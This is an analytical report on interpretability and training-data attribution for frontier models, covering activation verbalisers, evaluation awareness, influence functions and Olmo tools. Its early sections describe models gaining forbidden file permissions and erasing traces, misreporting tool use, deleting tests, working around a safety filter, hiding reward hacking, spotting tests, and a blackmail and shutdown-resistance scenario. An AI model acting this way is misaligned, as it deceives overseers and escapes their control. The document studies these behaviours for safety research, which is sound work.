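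In one case, an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The verbaliser's descriptions mentioned Russian after only a few words, before any obvious clue. Staff suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers still in the original language, and later found such examples.

In another case, a coding tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported that the tool had returned 491. The verbaliser described this report as deceptive, but only once the model had given the number. A circuit trace showed that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and had then relied on its own answer. Without the trace, the verbaliser's output could have made a fairly innocent error look like a planned lie.

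The most striking cases come from early versions of Mythos Preview:

| What the model did | What the verbaliser described | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Gained file permissions it wasn't supposed to have, then removed the evidence | A cleanup to avoid detection | Called the method "sneaky", but said the cleanup would keep file comparisons tidy |
| Accidentally saw a forbidden answer and submitted it | A need to avoid suspicion | Reasoned that its margin of error should look tight but still plausible |
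| Used macros against instructions and added a variable stating that it hadn't | A trick to mislead a grader | Nothing about grading |
| Broke a test and deleted the file, despite an instruction not to modify tests | Worry about a penalty for the deletion | Argued that removing a file is different from modifying it |

Only the last two cases involve concerns about grading that never appear in the model's written reasoning. In the second case, anyone who read the reasoning could have seen that the model was hiding something.

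The last case is also weaker than it looks, because the model was told that most of its reward would come from making the failing tests pass. A verbaliser that recovered this text could have inferred from it that the model was worried about its grade. Anthropic found no sparse autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader in this case, but it trusted the verbaliser because the theme appeared on about 10% of the tokens. It suspected that the autoencoder had missed the feature. That may be right, but repetition is only weak evidence if the verbaliser makes the same inference each time. Anthropic didn't test whether thoughts about a grader affected the model's behaviour in either of the last two cases.

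The descriptions sometimes made a model look better. When a safety filter blocked Mythos Preview from adding a dangerous setting to a script, the model planned a workaround. Autoencoder features for secrecy and rule-breaking were active, but the verbaliser indicated that the model considered the workaround legitimate. If accurate, this information would help someone decide whether a model is scheming or confused.

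A controlled experiment gives a better idea of how much verbalisers help. Anthropic's researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. AI agents then had to discover why it behaved oddly. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with a verbaliser but no training data succeeded 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. But when agents could search the part of the training data that contained the relevant documents, they did well without a verbaliser, and adding one didn't help.

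### Recognising a test

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, found no serious misbehaviour in Opus 4.6, but the model often mentioned that someone might be testing it. Apollo therefore decided not to give a formal assessment.

Before it had a verbaliser, Anthropic tried to address this problem by steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from awareness of being tested. Features for this awareness had become much more active on safety tests during that model's training. To find a direction for steering, researchers record a model's activations on pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair indicates a test, and take the difference. They then subtract this difference from the model's activations while it runs.

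When Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6, suppressing one of four such patterns moderately increased bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions. The rate was still lower than for Sonnet 4.5 without steering. Anthropic notes that recognising a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case suppressing it would make the model look worse than it is in real use.

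Researchers used the verbaliser to check whether the steering had worked. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and it could use this to blackmail the engineer. Steering almost eliminated written remarks about being tested, but in many transcripts the verbaliser still found signs that the model recognised the test. The steered model may therefore have behaved differently than it would in a situation it believed was real.

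Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later measured test recognition in 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6, seven for alignment and nine for capabilities. They ran the verbaliser on 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as a case of recognition if at least one description indicated that the model had recognised a test. By this measure, the recognition rate was above 5% in 10 of the 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, but below 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

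The 5% threshold comes from a comparison with ordinary coding sessions, in which the verbaliser flagged 2 out of 50. With so few sessions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%, so an evaluation only slightly above 5% may be no different from ordinary use. A single flagged description out of 50 is enough to count a transcript, which also magnifies small errors. If the method wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 at random, it would flag about 4.9% of transcripts.

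The researchers also changed how likely the model was to suspect a test. Steering it towards test awareness raised the measured rate in all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all eleven evaluations. These results are encouraging, but the verbaliser may simply have detected the pattern that the researchers added by steering, and a realistic prompt looks less like a test to the verbaliser as well as to the model. The researchers recommend using the rates only for comparisons, since a rate of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

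In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reports that in about 29% of conversations from its main behavioural tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test. The verbaliser flagged only seven of about 2,700 responses from real coding sessions. A separate probe for test awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar gap without access to the model's activations. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic quotes the institute's finding that the model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, against about 11% for two earlier models. But when the institute asked which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% and 72% for the earlier models. Asking takes far fewer resources than training a verbaliser, but a model may notice clues only once someone asks, and a deceptive model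 could lie.

### How far this was outside research

When the Mythos Preview card came out, Benjamin Sturgeon at first felt that only a few companies and the American and Chinese governments could still make a real difference to AI safety. In *Contributing to Technical Research in the AI Safety End Game*, Sturgeon writes that reading the card changed this view. The oracle paper had appeared less than four months before the card, on 17 December 2025, and Sturgeon concludes that labs might apply the right outside technique to their most advanced models within weeks.

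The adoption was even faster than Sturgeon suggests, since Anthropic had already used its version on Opus 4.6 in February. But Anthropic had helped produce the paper. Adam Karvonen led the project as a MATS fellow, jointly supervised by Owain Evans of the research group Truthful AI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic. Three other Anthropic employees ran the experiments on Claude Haiku 3.5, which required access that outsiders don't have. Anthropic therefore knew about the method before publication, so the time between the paper and the system cards is weak evidence of how quickly a lab would adopt an idea from outside researchers.

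Sturgeon's other example of fast adoption is the emotion patterns that Anthropic used for steering. They came from Anthropic's own research, and according to Sturgeon's dates, the paper on them appeared two days after the system card.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic's verbaliser draws on the oracle paper. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic describes the tool as "building on our work in Karvonen et al.", but the training method is different. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues credit that method to Kit Fraser-Taliente, who invented it as a member of the Anthropic Fellows Program. They don't date the invention, so it may have come before or after the oracle paper. All four Anthropic researchers on the oracle paper also worked on Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' later paper. The two methods are probably best seen as related projects by overlapping groups that shared ideas.

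Anthropic would probably have developed something similar without Karvonen's project. Roger and Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023, and Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same method as Fraser-Taliente. The oracle paper may still have saved Anthropic some time by showing that a verbaliser could report knowledge that wasn't in the text. Its simpler training also compares well with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method. When they turned their verbaliser into a question-answering oracle, they found that starting instead from a model trained to predict nearby text often worked about as well and took less computing power.

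The case is stronger evidence for fellowships than for publication as a route to impact. MATS enabled Karvonen to work with someone at Anthropic who could use the results. The Anthropic Fellows Program produced the method itself, and Fraser-Taliente is now one of the company's authors. Subhash Kantamneni, who had earlier helped show that sparse autoencoders often perform worse than simple probes, also joined Anthropic and worked on both papers. Lab staff were supervisors and co-authors from the start, which goes well beyond Nanda's advice to stay in touch with them. The case is less encouraging for researchers without such connections.

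Sturgeon has a stronger example in emergent misalignment, which Evans's group helped discover. The group found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Both system cards mention this effect when discussing whether a flaw in training could have wider consequences. According to Sturgeon, work like this reaches labs because it reveals a problem they can't ignore and states it simply. This doesn't require anyone at a lab to adopt a new tool.

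### Effects on training and release

Anthropic clearly used verbalisers to assess both models, but there is much less evidence that the verbalisers changed a decision. The strongest candidate for such a change is the language-switching problem in Opus 4.6. If staff corrected the faulty examples after finding them, as seems likely, the verbaliser contributed to a change in training. A simple search for English prompts with Russian answers could have found the same examples, but only if someone already suspected they existed.

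For Mythos Preview, the documented changes to training came from methods other than verbalisers. Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged those on which features for deception, cheating and similar concepts were unusually active. Staff reviewed the most worrying groups of transcripts and sometimes fixed the problems they found. This system used sparse autoencoders, which can process far more text than a verbaliser with the same amount of compute. Autoencoders therefore affected the training of a frontier model, even though probes have had more success as safeguards. Anthropic also adjusted the training several times in response to reckless behaviour, but this behaviour was visible in the model's actions.

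Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners largely because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Before giving its own staff wide access, the company had introduced a 24-hour review by people from its alignment, interpretability and security teams. The model passed, and Anthropic later admitted that it hadn't been aware of the level of risk when it made that decision.

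The verbaliser affected how confident Anthropic was in its other tests. The company considered the 29% rate at which the model privately recognised tests low enough that, together with other evidence, it still had a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's behaviour. A much higher rate might have led it to redesign the tests or delay wider use. But Anthropic had not measured this on earlier models, so it had no rate for comparison. The verbaliser may also miss some cases, since on the blackmail test of Opus 4.6 it detected recognition less often than the model mentioned it in writing.

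It is unclear whether other frontier labs use verbalisers to assess their models. They could train their own, since Karvonen and colleagues have released their code, as has Anthropic. Anthropic has also released trained verbalisers for several open-weight models, and anyone can try them on Neuronpedia. Outsiders can use these to study how often verbalisers invent things.

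## Influence functions and secret training data

A verbaliser's output gave Anthropic's staff a clue to why Claude Opus 4.6 had answered in Russian, but they still had to find the faulty training examples themselves. Data attribution is meant to find such examples directly. Its best-known method, the influence function, comes from 1970s statistics. It is a formula that estimates how a model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. Only people with access to a frontier model's secret training data can apply it to that model, so adoption by labs matters even more for data attribution than for interpretability.

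### The formula

Training looks for parameters θ that minimise the average loss J(θ). The loss on a single example z, written L(z, θ), measures how badly the model does on that example. Suppose a developer gives z a small extra weight ε. Training then minimises

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At a minimum the slope is zero, and the slope of J was already zero at the old parameters. If the parameters move by a small amount Δ, the slope of J becomes roughly HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, a table of how quickly the slope changes in each direction. The extra weight adds ε times the example's own slope, or gradient, ∇L(z, θ). For the total to be zero again,

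HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

Δ = −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The change in the parameters is minus the inverse Hessian times the gradient of the loss on example z, scaled by the change in z's weight. The gradient points in the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest, so the minus sign moves the parameters towards fitting z better. The inverse Hessian keeps the movement small in directions that would sharply raise the loss on the other examples.

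The smallest useful case is estimating the mean of 1, 2 and 9 by least squares. The loss on each number is ½(z − θ)², and the value of θ that minimises the average loss is the mean, 4. The gradient for the number 9 is θ − z = 4 − 9 = −5, and the Hessian is 1. Each number has a weight of 1/3, so removing the 9 means setting ε to −1/3:

Δ = −(−1/3) × 1 × (−5) = −1.67

The influence function therefore estimates that the fitted value would fall from 4 to 2.33. It actually falls to 1.5, the mean of 1 and 2. The estimated drop is too small because it uses the Hessian from before the removal. Without the 9, the Hessian is only 2/3, and dividing −1.67 by 2/3 gives the actual change, −2.5.

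This error shrinks quickly as the dataset grows. With N numbers, the true change is N/(N − 1) times the estimate, so with a million numbers the two differ by one part in a million. Influence functions have other problems on language models.

Developers usually care about an answer more than about the parameters themselves. They can estimate the effect on the answer's log-probability, f, by multiplying by one more gradient:

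change in f = −ε ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

They can then compute this for every training example and rank the results.

### What the approximations cost

A model with 52 billion parameters has a Hessian with about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far more than anyone can store. The formula also assumes that training has reached the single best setting of the parameters, as it does in least squares. A language model has many equally good settings, and developers stop training before reaching any of them. Partly for this reason, influence functions had often failed to predict what happened when researchers retrained a neural network.

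Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, therefore used the formula to estimate only how the finished model would change if it learned a little more from one example while staying close to its current parameters and outputs. This narrower question is easier to define, but they expect the estimate to miss large reorganisations during training.

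The researchers made the Hessian manageable with an approximation called EK-FAC, which builds each layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller tables, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full part of the Hessian would have 16 trillion entries, but EK-FAC needs only about 21 million numbers. In tests on models of up to 810 million parameters, it was about as accurate as the standard method and much faster. But it ignores interactions between layers, and the researchers applied it only to the layers that contain neurons, leaving out the attention layers.

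Calculating gradients for all the training examples takes even more computation, about as much as pretraining the model, and a simple implementation has to repeat this for every answer. To reduce the computation, Grosse and colleagues tried running a keyword search first and calculating gradients only for the best 10,000 matches, but this misses texts that are related in meaning but share few words. They also tried calculating each training gradient once and comparing it with many answers at the same time.

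A third possibility is to compress every gradient and store it. Cheng, Bae and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, estimate that storing about 16,000 numbers for each of 60 billion training sequences would take roughly a petabyte. A large lab can afford that, although the first pass would still cost about as much as pretraining. Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, is much easier. Gradients for a million examples, with four times as many numbers for each, would take about 66 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop.

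Cheng and colleagues compare gradient-based methods with two other families. One of these, retraining-based methods, measures the effect of training data directly by training many models on different parts of the data and comparing their answers. One such method, Datamodels, trains more than 100,000 networks, which is infeasible for a large language model. Researchers use retraining-based methods on small models to check the accuracy of methods that need less compute.

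Similarity-based methods look for training examples that resemble the answer, in their words or in the activations they produce. They need no gradients, but a similar example isn't necessarily a cause. If a thousand web pages state the same fact, each resembles the answer, but removing any one of them changes nothing. In one image comparison that Cheng and colleagues cite, a similarity method found pictures that looked more alike than those found by retraining, but it was worse at predicting the effect of removing them.

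### Anthropic's 2023 study

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four Anthropic models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest network in earlier work of this kind had 300 million parameters. The three main researchers were affiliated with the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, but they needed Anthropic's models and training data, so they worked closely with the lab from the start.

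Anthropic's *Influence functions* examines whether models merely splice together passages from their training data. If they did, it explains, the most influential passages would contain nearly the same thoughts as the answer. In the best-known example, an AI assistant said it didn't consent to being shut down and would prefer to continue existing. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared phrases with this answer but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America, which were used to "existing under their own authority". For the largest model, the top passage came from a novel in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert.

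This pattern also held for programming, mathematics and other languages, with larger models drawing on more abstractly related passages. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the assistant's apparent wish to survive came from imitating descriptions of similar behaviour, not from sophisticated planning. That is plausible for these models, but the study covered only pretraining, and the assistant that gave the answer was a larger model with further training. The results show where the model could have learned such an answer, but they don't explain why the finished assistant gave it.

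Influence was also spread across many passages. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the question. Few passages had an influence of 0.1, which means that one more copy of the passage would make the answer about 10% more likely. A developer who deleted the ten most influential passages would therefore probably see no difference, and would have to filter out a whole type of text to change the behaviour.

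Strangely, passages had almost no influence when their key phrases came in the wrong order. For a question about the first American president, a text that names Washington before the office would have far less influence than one that names the office first. This may be a real limit on how these models learned, or partly a flaw in the approximation.

The study was research use. Anthropic learned something about how its models generalise, and the paper doesn't report any change to a product.

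### Later tests of accuracy

Grosse and colleagues had checked their estimates against the narrower question about the finished model, and they left open how well that question captures what happens in training. Later tests were often discouraging. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions did poorly on most of their tasks. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged. More fundamentally, they objected that a change in a model's parameters doesn't necessarily correspond to a change in its behaviour. If that is the main problem, approximating the Hessian better won't solve it.

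*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of three practical tasks: choosing training data, finding unsafe training examples and finding the evidence behind a fact. The researchers also included simple alternatives, which they thought earlier papers tended to overlook. For the safety task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among about 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, some of the harmless examples were refusals of dangerous requests, which resemble unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour. For the task about facts, they replaced names in the evidence, for example Microsoft with Google, so that a keyword search couldn't match them.

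The table shows some results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The scores for unsafe examples measure how well a method ranks those examples above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.01. The last column shows the share of the relevant evidence that appears in a method's first 50 results.

| Method | Unsafe examples | Unsafe examples among lookalikes | Evidence for facts |
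|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | not tested | not tested | 0.313 |
| Similar activations | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Similar gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 |
| LESS, a newer gradient method | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 |
| WildGuard, a text classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 | not tested |

The classifier was the only one of these methods that could reliably tell an unsafe example from a refusal. Jiao and colleagues write that attribution consistently beat the simple methods at tracing facts, but by this measure the results varied by model. All five attribution methods they tried beat the simple methods on one smaller model. On another, only two of the five did better than picking examples with similar activations, and on the 8-billion-parameter model the best gradient method was ahead by only 0.001.

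The safety task was somewhat unfair to attribution, though. WildGuard does well because its developers already knew what unsafe text looks like. A developer would most want attribution when a new behaviour appears that nobody understands, and no ready-made classifier exists for it.

Scale was another problem. Jiao and colleagues couldn't run EK-FAC on the 8-billion-parameter model, though Anthropic had used it two years earlier on a model more than six times as large. So the size of the model an attribution method can handle depends a good deal on who runs it.

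By October 2026, researchers had a better idea of why gradient methods fail. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each appeared in 50. The share found by EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. TrackStar, a method designed for the scale of pretraining, never found more than 35%. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test question reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. Keyword search did well throughout, because the invented facts had distinctive names.

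Yu and colleagues found that only a few words in each document carried the relevant information, and that the usual methods averaged them with the rest. The standard loss makes this worse because it multiplies a word's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that word. Once the model has learned a fact thoroughly, p might be 0.99 for the word that states it, so that word's gradient is multiplied by 0.01, while the gradient of an uninformative word with a p of 0.5 is multiplied by 0.5.

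They removed this factor and scored each document by its ten most influential words. In one test with a very simple gradient method, each change alone raised the share of correct documents from 1% to about a third, and both together raised it to 100%. Removing the factor also improved results on an existing benchmark by up to 4.9 times. If such a small correction can matter this much, some earlier negative results may reflect particular implementations more than attribution in general. But the main test used fine-tuning on made-up facts, which is much tidier than pretraining on the web.

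Other researchers have looked for alternatives to parameter gradients. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) argues that the effect of one example is spread too thinly over billions of parameters, and uses activations and their gradients instead. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method that adjusts one copy of the model towards an answer and another away from it, and compares their losses on each training example. Its rankings agreed well with those from models retrained from scratch. *Concept Influence* (2026) extends attribution from single answers to any behaviour that researchers can express as a differentiable score, which is closer to what a safety team needs.

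Courts and regulators still have no single data attribution method that they could simply adopt. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that a single type of method may give an incomplete view, and that people could pick whichever type supports their claim. In a copyright case, for example, a publisher and a developer could each present a respectable method and reach opposite conclusions.

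Reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own outputs, is a more serious gap for frontier models. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), no attribution method for reinforcement learning had a sound theoretical basis, and it was unclear how to handle a model trained in several stages. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studies a fully open Olmo model and leaves reinforcement learning from human feedback for future work.

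### Why labs would keep attribution to themselves

Cheng and colleagues did their research for the Future of Life Foundation in June 2024, and their organisation, Convergence Analysis, published it in January 2025. They argue that labs have good reasons to develop attribution for their own use. It could show which sources cause false claims and which data isn't worth training on, and so lead to smaller, better models. A lab already has permission to see its own data, and its researchers would ask far fewer questions than the public.

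Opening the tool to outsiders is much less attractive to labs. Attribution returns training examples, so it would reveal how a lab chooses its data, which is part of its competitive advantage. Some of the data is private or under licence. Authors could also check whether a model had learned from their books, which would help them sue. Most customers, meanwhile, have shown little interest in which documents influenced an answer.

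Developers' public descriptions of their training data fit this account. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* cites the system card for Claude 4, which describes a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, data from third parties and contractors, data from users who opted in, and data that Anthropic generated. Nobody could do data attribution from these categories alone. Disclosure may also be shrinking, since Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic stopped publishing certain details about contaminated training data.

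Cheng and colleagues think governments are highly unlikely to force labs to open up. The United States wouldn't want to help Chinese competitors by making American companies publish their data. The European Union cares more about transparency but would face strong resistance, and attribution is a niche tool that few regulators have reason to think about. The EU's AI Act has so far been roughly consistent with this argument, since it requires a summary of the training data and not the data itself.

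The argument is convincing about public access, but reducing risk doesn't require public access. Cheng and colleagues themselves describe a more modest arrangement in which auditors run attribution queries inside the company without publishing the data. A lab could also return only the title of a source, or only results from public collections such as Wikipedia. OpenAI's agreements with embedded assessors, who can reportedly get training data, came about without a law and make audits inside the company look more realistic than they did in 2024.

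If labs do have such strong private incentives, outside work on attribution has less counterfactual impact, because the labs would eventually build the tools themselves. It is a little surprising, then, that there are so few signs of them doing so.

### The forecast of two to five years

Cheng and colleagues predicted that efficient and accurate attribution on frontier models would take another two to five years (mid-2026 to mid-2029). They expected researchers to spend one to two years showing that compressed gradients stay accurate, while developing good ways to test this over about the same period. A lab would then need at least another year, and perhaps two or three, to apply the method to a frontier model.

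In December 2026, about two and a half years later, the work on testing is roughly on schedule. Jiao and colleagues published their benchmark after about a year, and Yu and colleagues followed with a more controlled one. The results are less encouraging, because standard methods lose accuracy under fairly ordinary conditions, such as when many documents repeat the same fact. Yu and colleagues found corrections that are promising but only a few weeks old.

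The last step had to happen inside a lab, and no lab seems to have announced it. The earliest date in the forecast has therefore probably passed without success, though success by the latest date still looks possible. A lab could also have succeeded without saying so, since it would have little reason to reveal a better way of choosing training data.

One of the forecasters, Juhan Bae, was also a main contributor to Anthropic's 2023 study. His involvement gave the group unusual knowledge of the field, but people who work on a method often underestimate how long it will take. Cheng and colleagues suggested that progress might speed up once more people knew about recent advances, because several researchers they spoke to didn't. *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) had similarly found in interviews that most people who built models hadn't heard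 of attribution, and so didn't use it even when it would have suited their work. But lack of awareness can hardly be the main obstacle at a company like Anthropic, which published a major paper on the subject.

### How developers trace behaviour to data

Developers look for the causes of bad behaviour in their training data, but in the cases they have described, they mostly used simpler methods than influence functions. The most detailed case is OpenAI's investigation of the word "goblin", which led staff to the reward for the Nerdy personality.

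According to OpenAI, the habit spread because some of the outputs that the reward favoured became examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. The next round of training therefore reinforced the habit. A search of those examples also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most of the mentions of frogs were justified.

Influence functions would have solved only part of this problem. Applied to the fine-tuning data, they might have found the examples with goblins, and perhaps found the pigeons sooner. But they could not have traced those examples back to the reward that produced them. To trace a behaviour through several stages of training, a developer needs records of where each example came from, and these may be more useful than a better formula. OpenAI says the investigation gave its researchers new tools for auditing behaviour, but doesn't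 say whether any of them use formal attribution.

For the "Training-data review" section of its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic sampled several tens of thousands of transcripts of the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning and had other Claude models summarise them. The review found more stray foreign characters in the model's reasoning and more invented information. In one transcript, the model had no way to look up the price of three water heaters and made up a total of $8,400. This kind of review shows what a model did during training, but it isn't attribution because it doesn't identify the examples or rewards responsible.

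Formal attribution appears mainly in research papers. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier at Microsoft created 3,537 fake encyclopaedia articles for *DataDignity*, which tests whether a method can find the document behind an answer, even among decoys on the same topic that don't contain the answer.

| Case | How staff looked for the cause | Formal attribution? | Level of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 study | Influence functions | Yes | Research use |
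| Microsoft's fake encyclopaedia | Ranking of source documents | Yes | Research use |
| Russian answers from Opus 4.6 | Verbaliser, then inspection of the data | No | Assessment use, probably with an effect on training |
| Review of Sonnet 5's training | Summaries of transcripts | No | Assessment use |
| OpenAI's goblins | Comparison of outputs and word search | No | Effect on decisions |

In these cases, simple methods affected what developers did, while formal ones were used only in research. The table can't include work that developers keep secret, and they have more reason to hide work on training data than on safeguards. But a company willing to publish an embarrassing story about goblins would probably have mentioned influence functions if those methods had solved the problem.

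The most likely explanation is that developers can already search their data, and AI agents have made searching much easier. In Anthropic's experiment with a model trained to cheat, agents that could search the relevant training data did well without any interpretability tool. Attribution has to do better than this kind of search, and it should have its best chance when the training data that caused a behaviour shares no obvious words or topic with it, as when a model trained on insecure code becomes hostile in ordinary conversation.

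### Choosing better training data

Most of the benefits that Cheng and colleagues list would also make models more capable. They conclude that attribution may increase large-scale risks in the short to medium term by speeding up AI development, but that its value for alignment will probably outweigh this in the long run. They admit that the balance depends on how much weight one gives to each.

So far the methods are not very good at improving capabilities. Jiao and colleagues used them to choose pretraining data for a 1-billion-parameter model. At the later of two checkpoints, the model averaged 49.8% on seven tests with randomly chosen data and 50.3% with data chosen by similar gradients, which took 11 times as much computation. Data chosen by a simple classifier for educational text gave 50.6% and took only 7% more computation than random selection. In fine-tuning, both gradient methods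 did slightly worse on average than random selection.

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge data attribution methods by how useful they are for decisions about pretraining, and that attribution is especially valuable because it can explain why certain data helps. The paper acknowledges support from MATS and another AI safety group. If researchers take its advice, safety organisations will have helped to pay for better pretraining.

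A precise attribution method can also help someone concentrate bad data. In *Concept Influence*, a model trained on a full set of insecure code had an "evil" score of about 1%, while a model trained only on the examples that attribution ranked most influential scored about 10%. A developer would remove those examples, but someone who wanted a malicious model could train on them alone.

Still, the two uses need somewhat different tools. A developer who wants to improve a model's general abilities needs to raise the average quality of billions of documents, and a fast classifier does that well enough. A safety team trying to explain a strange behaviour may need to find 50 examples among millions without knowing what they have in common. A method that is too slow for the first job could be very good at the second, particularly on fine-tuning data, where there are far fewer examples to check.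 A researcher who worries about speeding up AI development can therefore work on tracing rare behaviours through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and leave the selection of pretraining data to the labs, which already have strong reasons to do it.

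## Data attribution on the fully open Olmo models

Frontier labs keep their training data secret, so outside researchers mostly test data attribution on models with public training data. Ai2's Olmo models are among the strongest of these, though they are small by frontier-lab standards.

### What Ai2 releases

Olmo 3 came out in late 2025 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameter versions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a release that covers every stage of training, including about 6 trillion tokens of pretraining text, the smaller datasets for later stages, the code, the training logs and the intermediate checkpoints. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected (preference training), and finally from reinforcement learning. Ai2 also publishes the evaluations it uses to measure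 the model's abilities during training.

Attribution research needs the training data, checkpoints, training recipe and evaluations. The data contains the possible causes of a behaviour, and the checkpoints show at which stage it appeared. For example, *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B, when asked to choose a sauce, picked pesto 5% of the time after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after preference training. Someone with only the finished model could see that it favours pesto but wouldn't know which training stage to examine for the reason. With the training recipe, researchers can remove some examples and train the model again, which is the most direct test of whether those examples caused the behaviour. The evaluations then show whether the change has damaged anything else.

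Retraining is expensive, though. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training one 32-billion-parameter model cost about $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 high-end chips. The base model took about 47 of those days and the later stages took nine. Few outsiders could afford to retrain a base model to test a theory about pretraining data, so they mostly retrain the later stages.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, did this with the older OLMo 2. They studied prompts that combined a harmful request with a formatting instruction. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* explains that the 7-billion-parameter model refused such prompts before preference training and complied afterwards, and that the researchers could see this change only because Ai2 had released both checkpoints. They used activations to find the preference pairs most similar to the change, and confirmed the cause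 by retraining on modified data.

### Matching text with OLMoTrace

Ai2 also offers OLMoTrace, a much simpler tool that anyone can use in a browser. It highlights the parts of a model's answer that appear word for word in the model's training data and shows the documents that contain them. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) made this fast by sorting the training data in advance. The sorted data works like a dictionary with one entry for every position in the data, where each entry is the text from that position onwards. To look up part of an answer, the tool jumps to where that text would be in alphabetical order. The longest match starting at that point in the answer is always in a neighbouring entry, so a single lookup finds it.

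The tool then keeps the matches that are least likely to occur by chance, which are usually long or contain rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' test, it keeps 23. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by how well their words fit the whole conversation. The whole process takes about 4.5 seconds.

Liu and colleagues give the example of a model stating that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. OLMoTrace finds the same words in the training data, and the user can often open the original web page to judge whether it is reliable.

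But a match doesn't prove cause, as Liu and colleagues warn, since many other pages probably give the same date. Relevant data doesn't guarantee an effect either. *Watch the Weights* (2025) found that 1.7% to 3.7% of the examples in one OLMo model's fine-tuning data were political, but found no corresponding change in the model's weights.

OLMoTrace can also miss real sources. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method on a measure of how highly the true source ranked, because every new name interrupts the match.

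Training can change a model's behaviour even when the data contains almost no text that matches the change. Preference training changed which brands Olmo 3 recommended, so *How Language Models Learn Taste* searched the 260,000 preference pairs for requests for advice in the same product categories. The favoured brand came first in only three preferred answers and one rejected answer. The model must have learned its new choices less directly, perhaps from examples unrelated to shopping.

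OLMoTrace is therefore most useful for checking whether a model has copied something. Explaining why a model behaves as it does requires a different method.

### Predicting the effects of preference data

In June 2026, Goodfire published predictive data debugging, a method for predicting what a preference dataset would teach a model before training on it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) studied Dolci, Olmo 3's dataset of 259,922 preference pairs.

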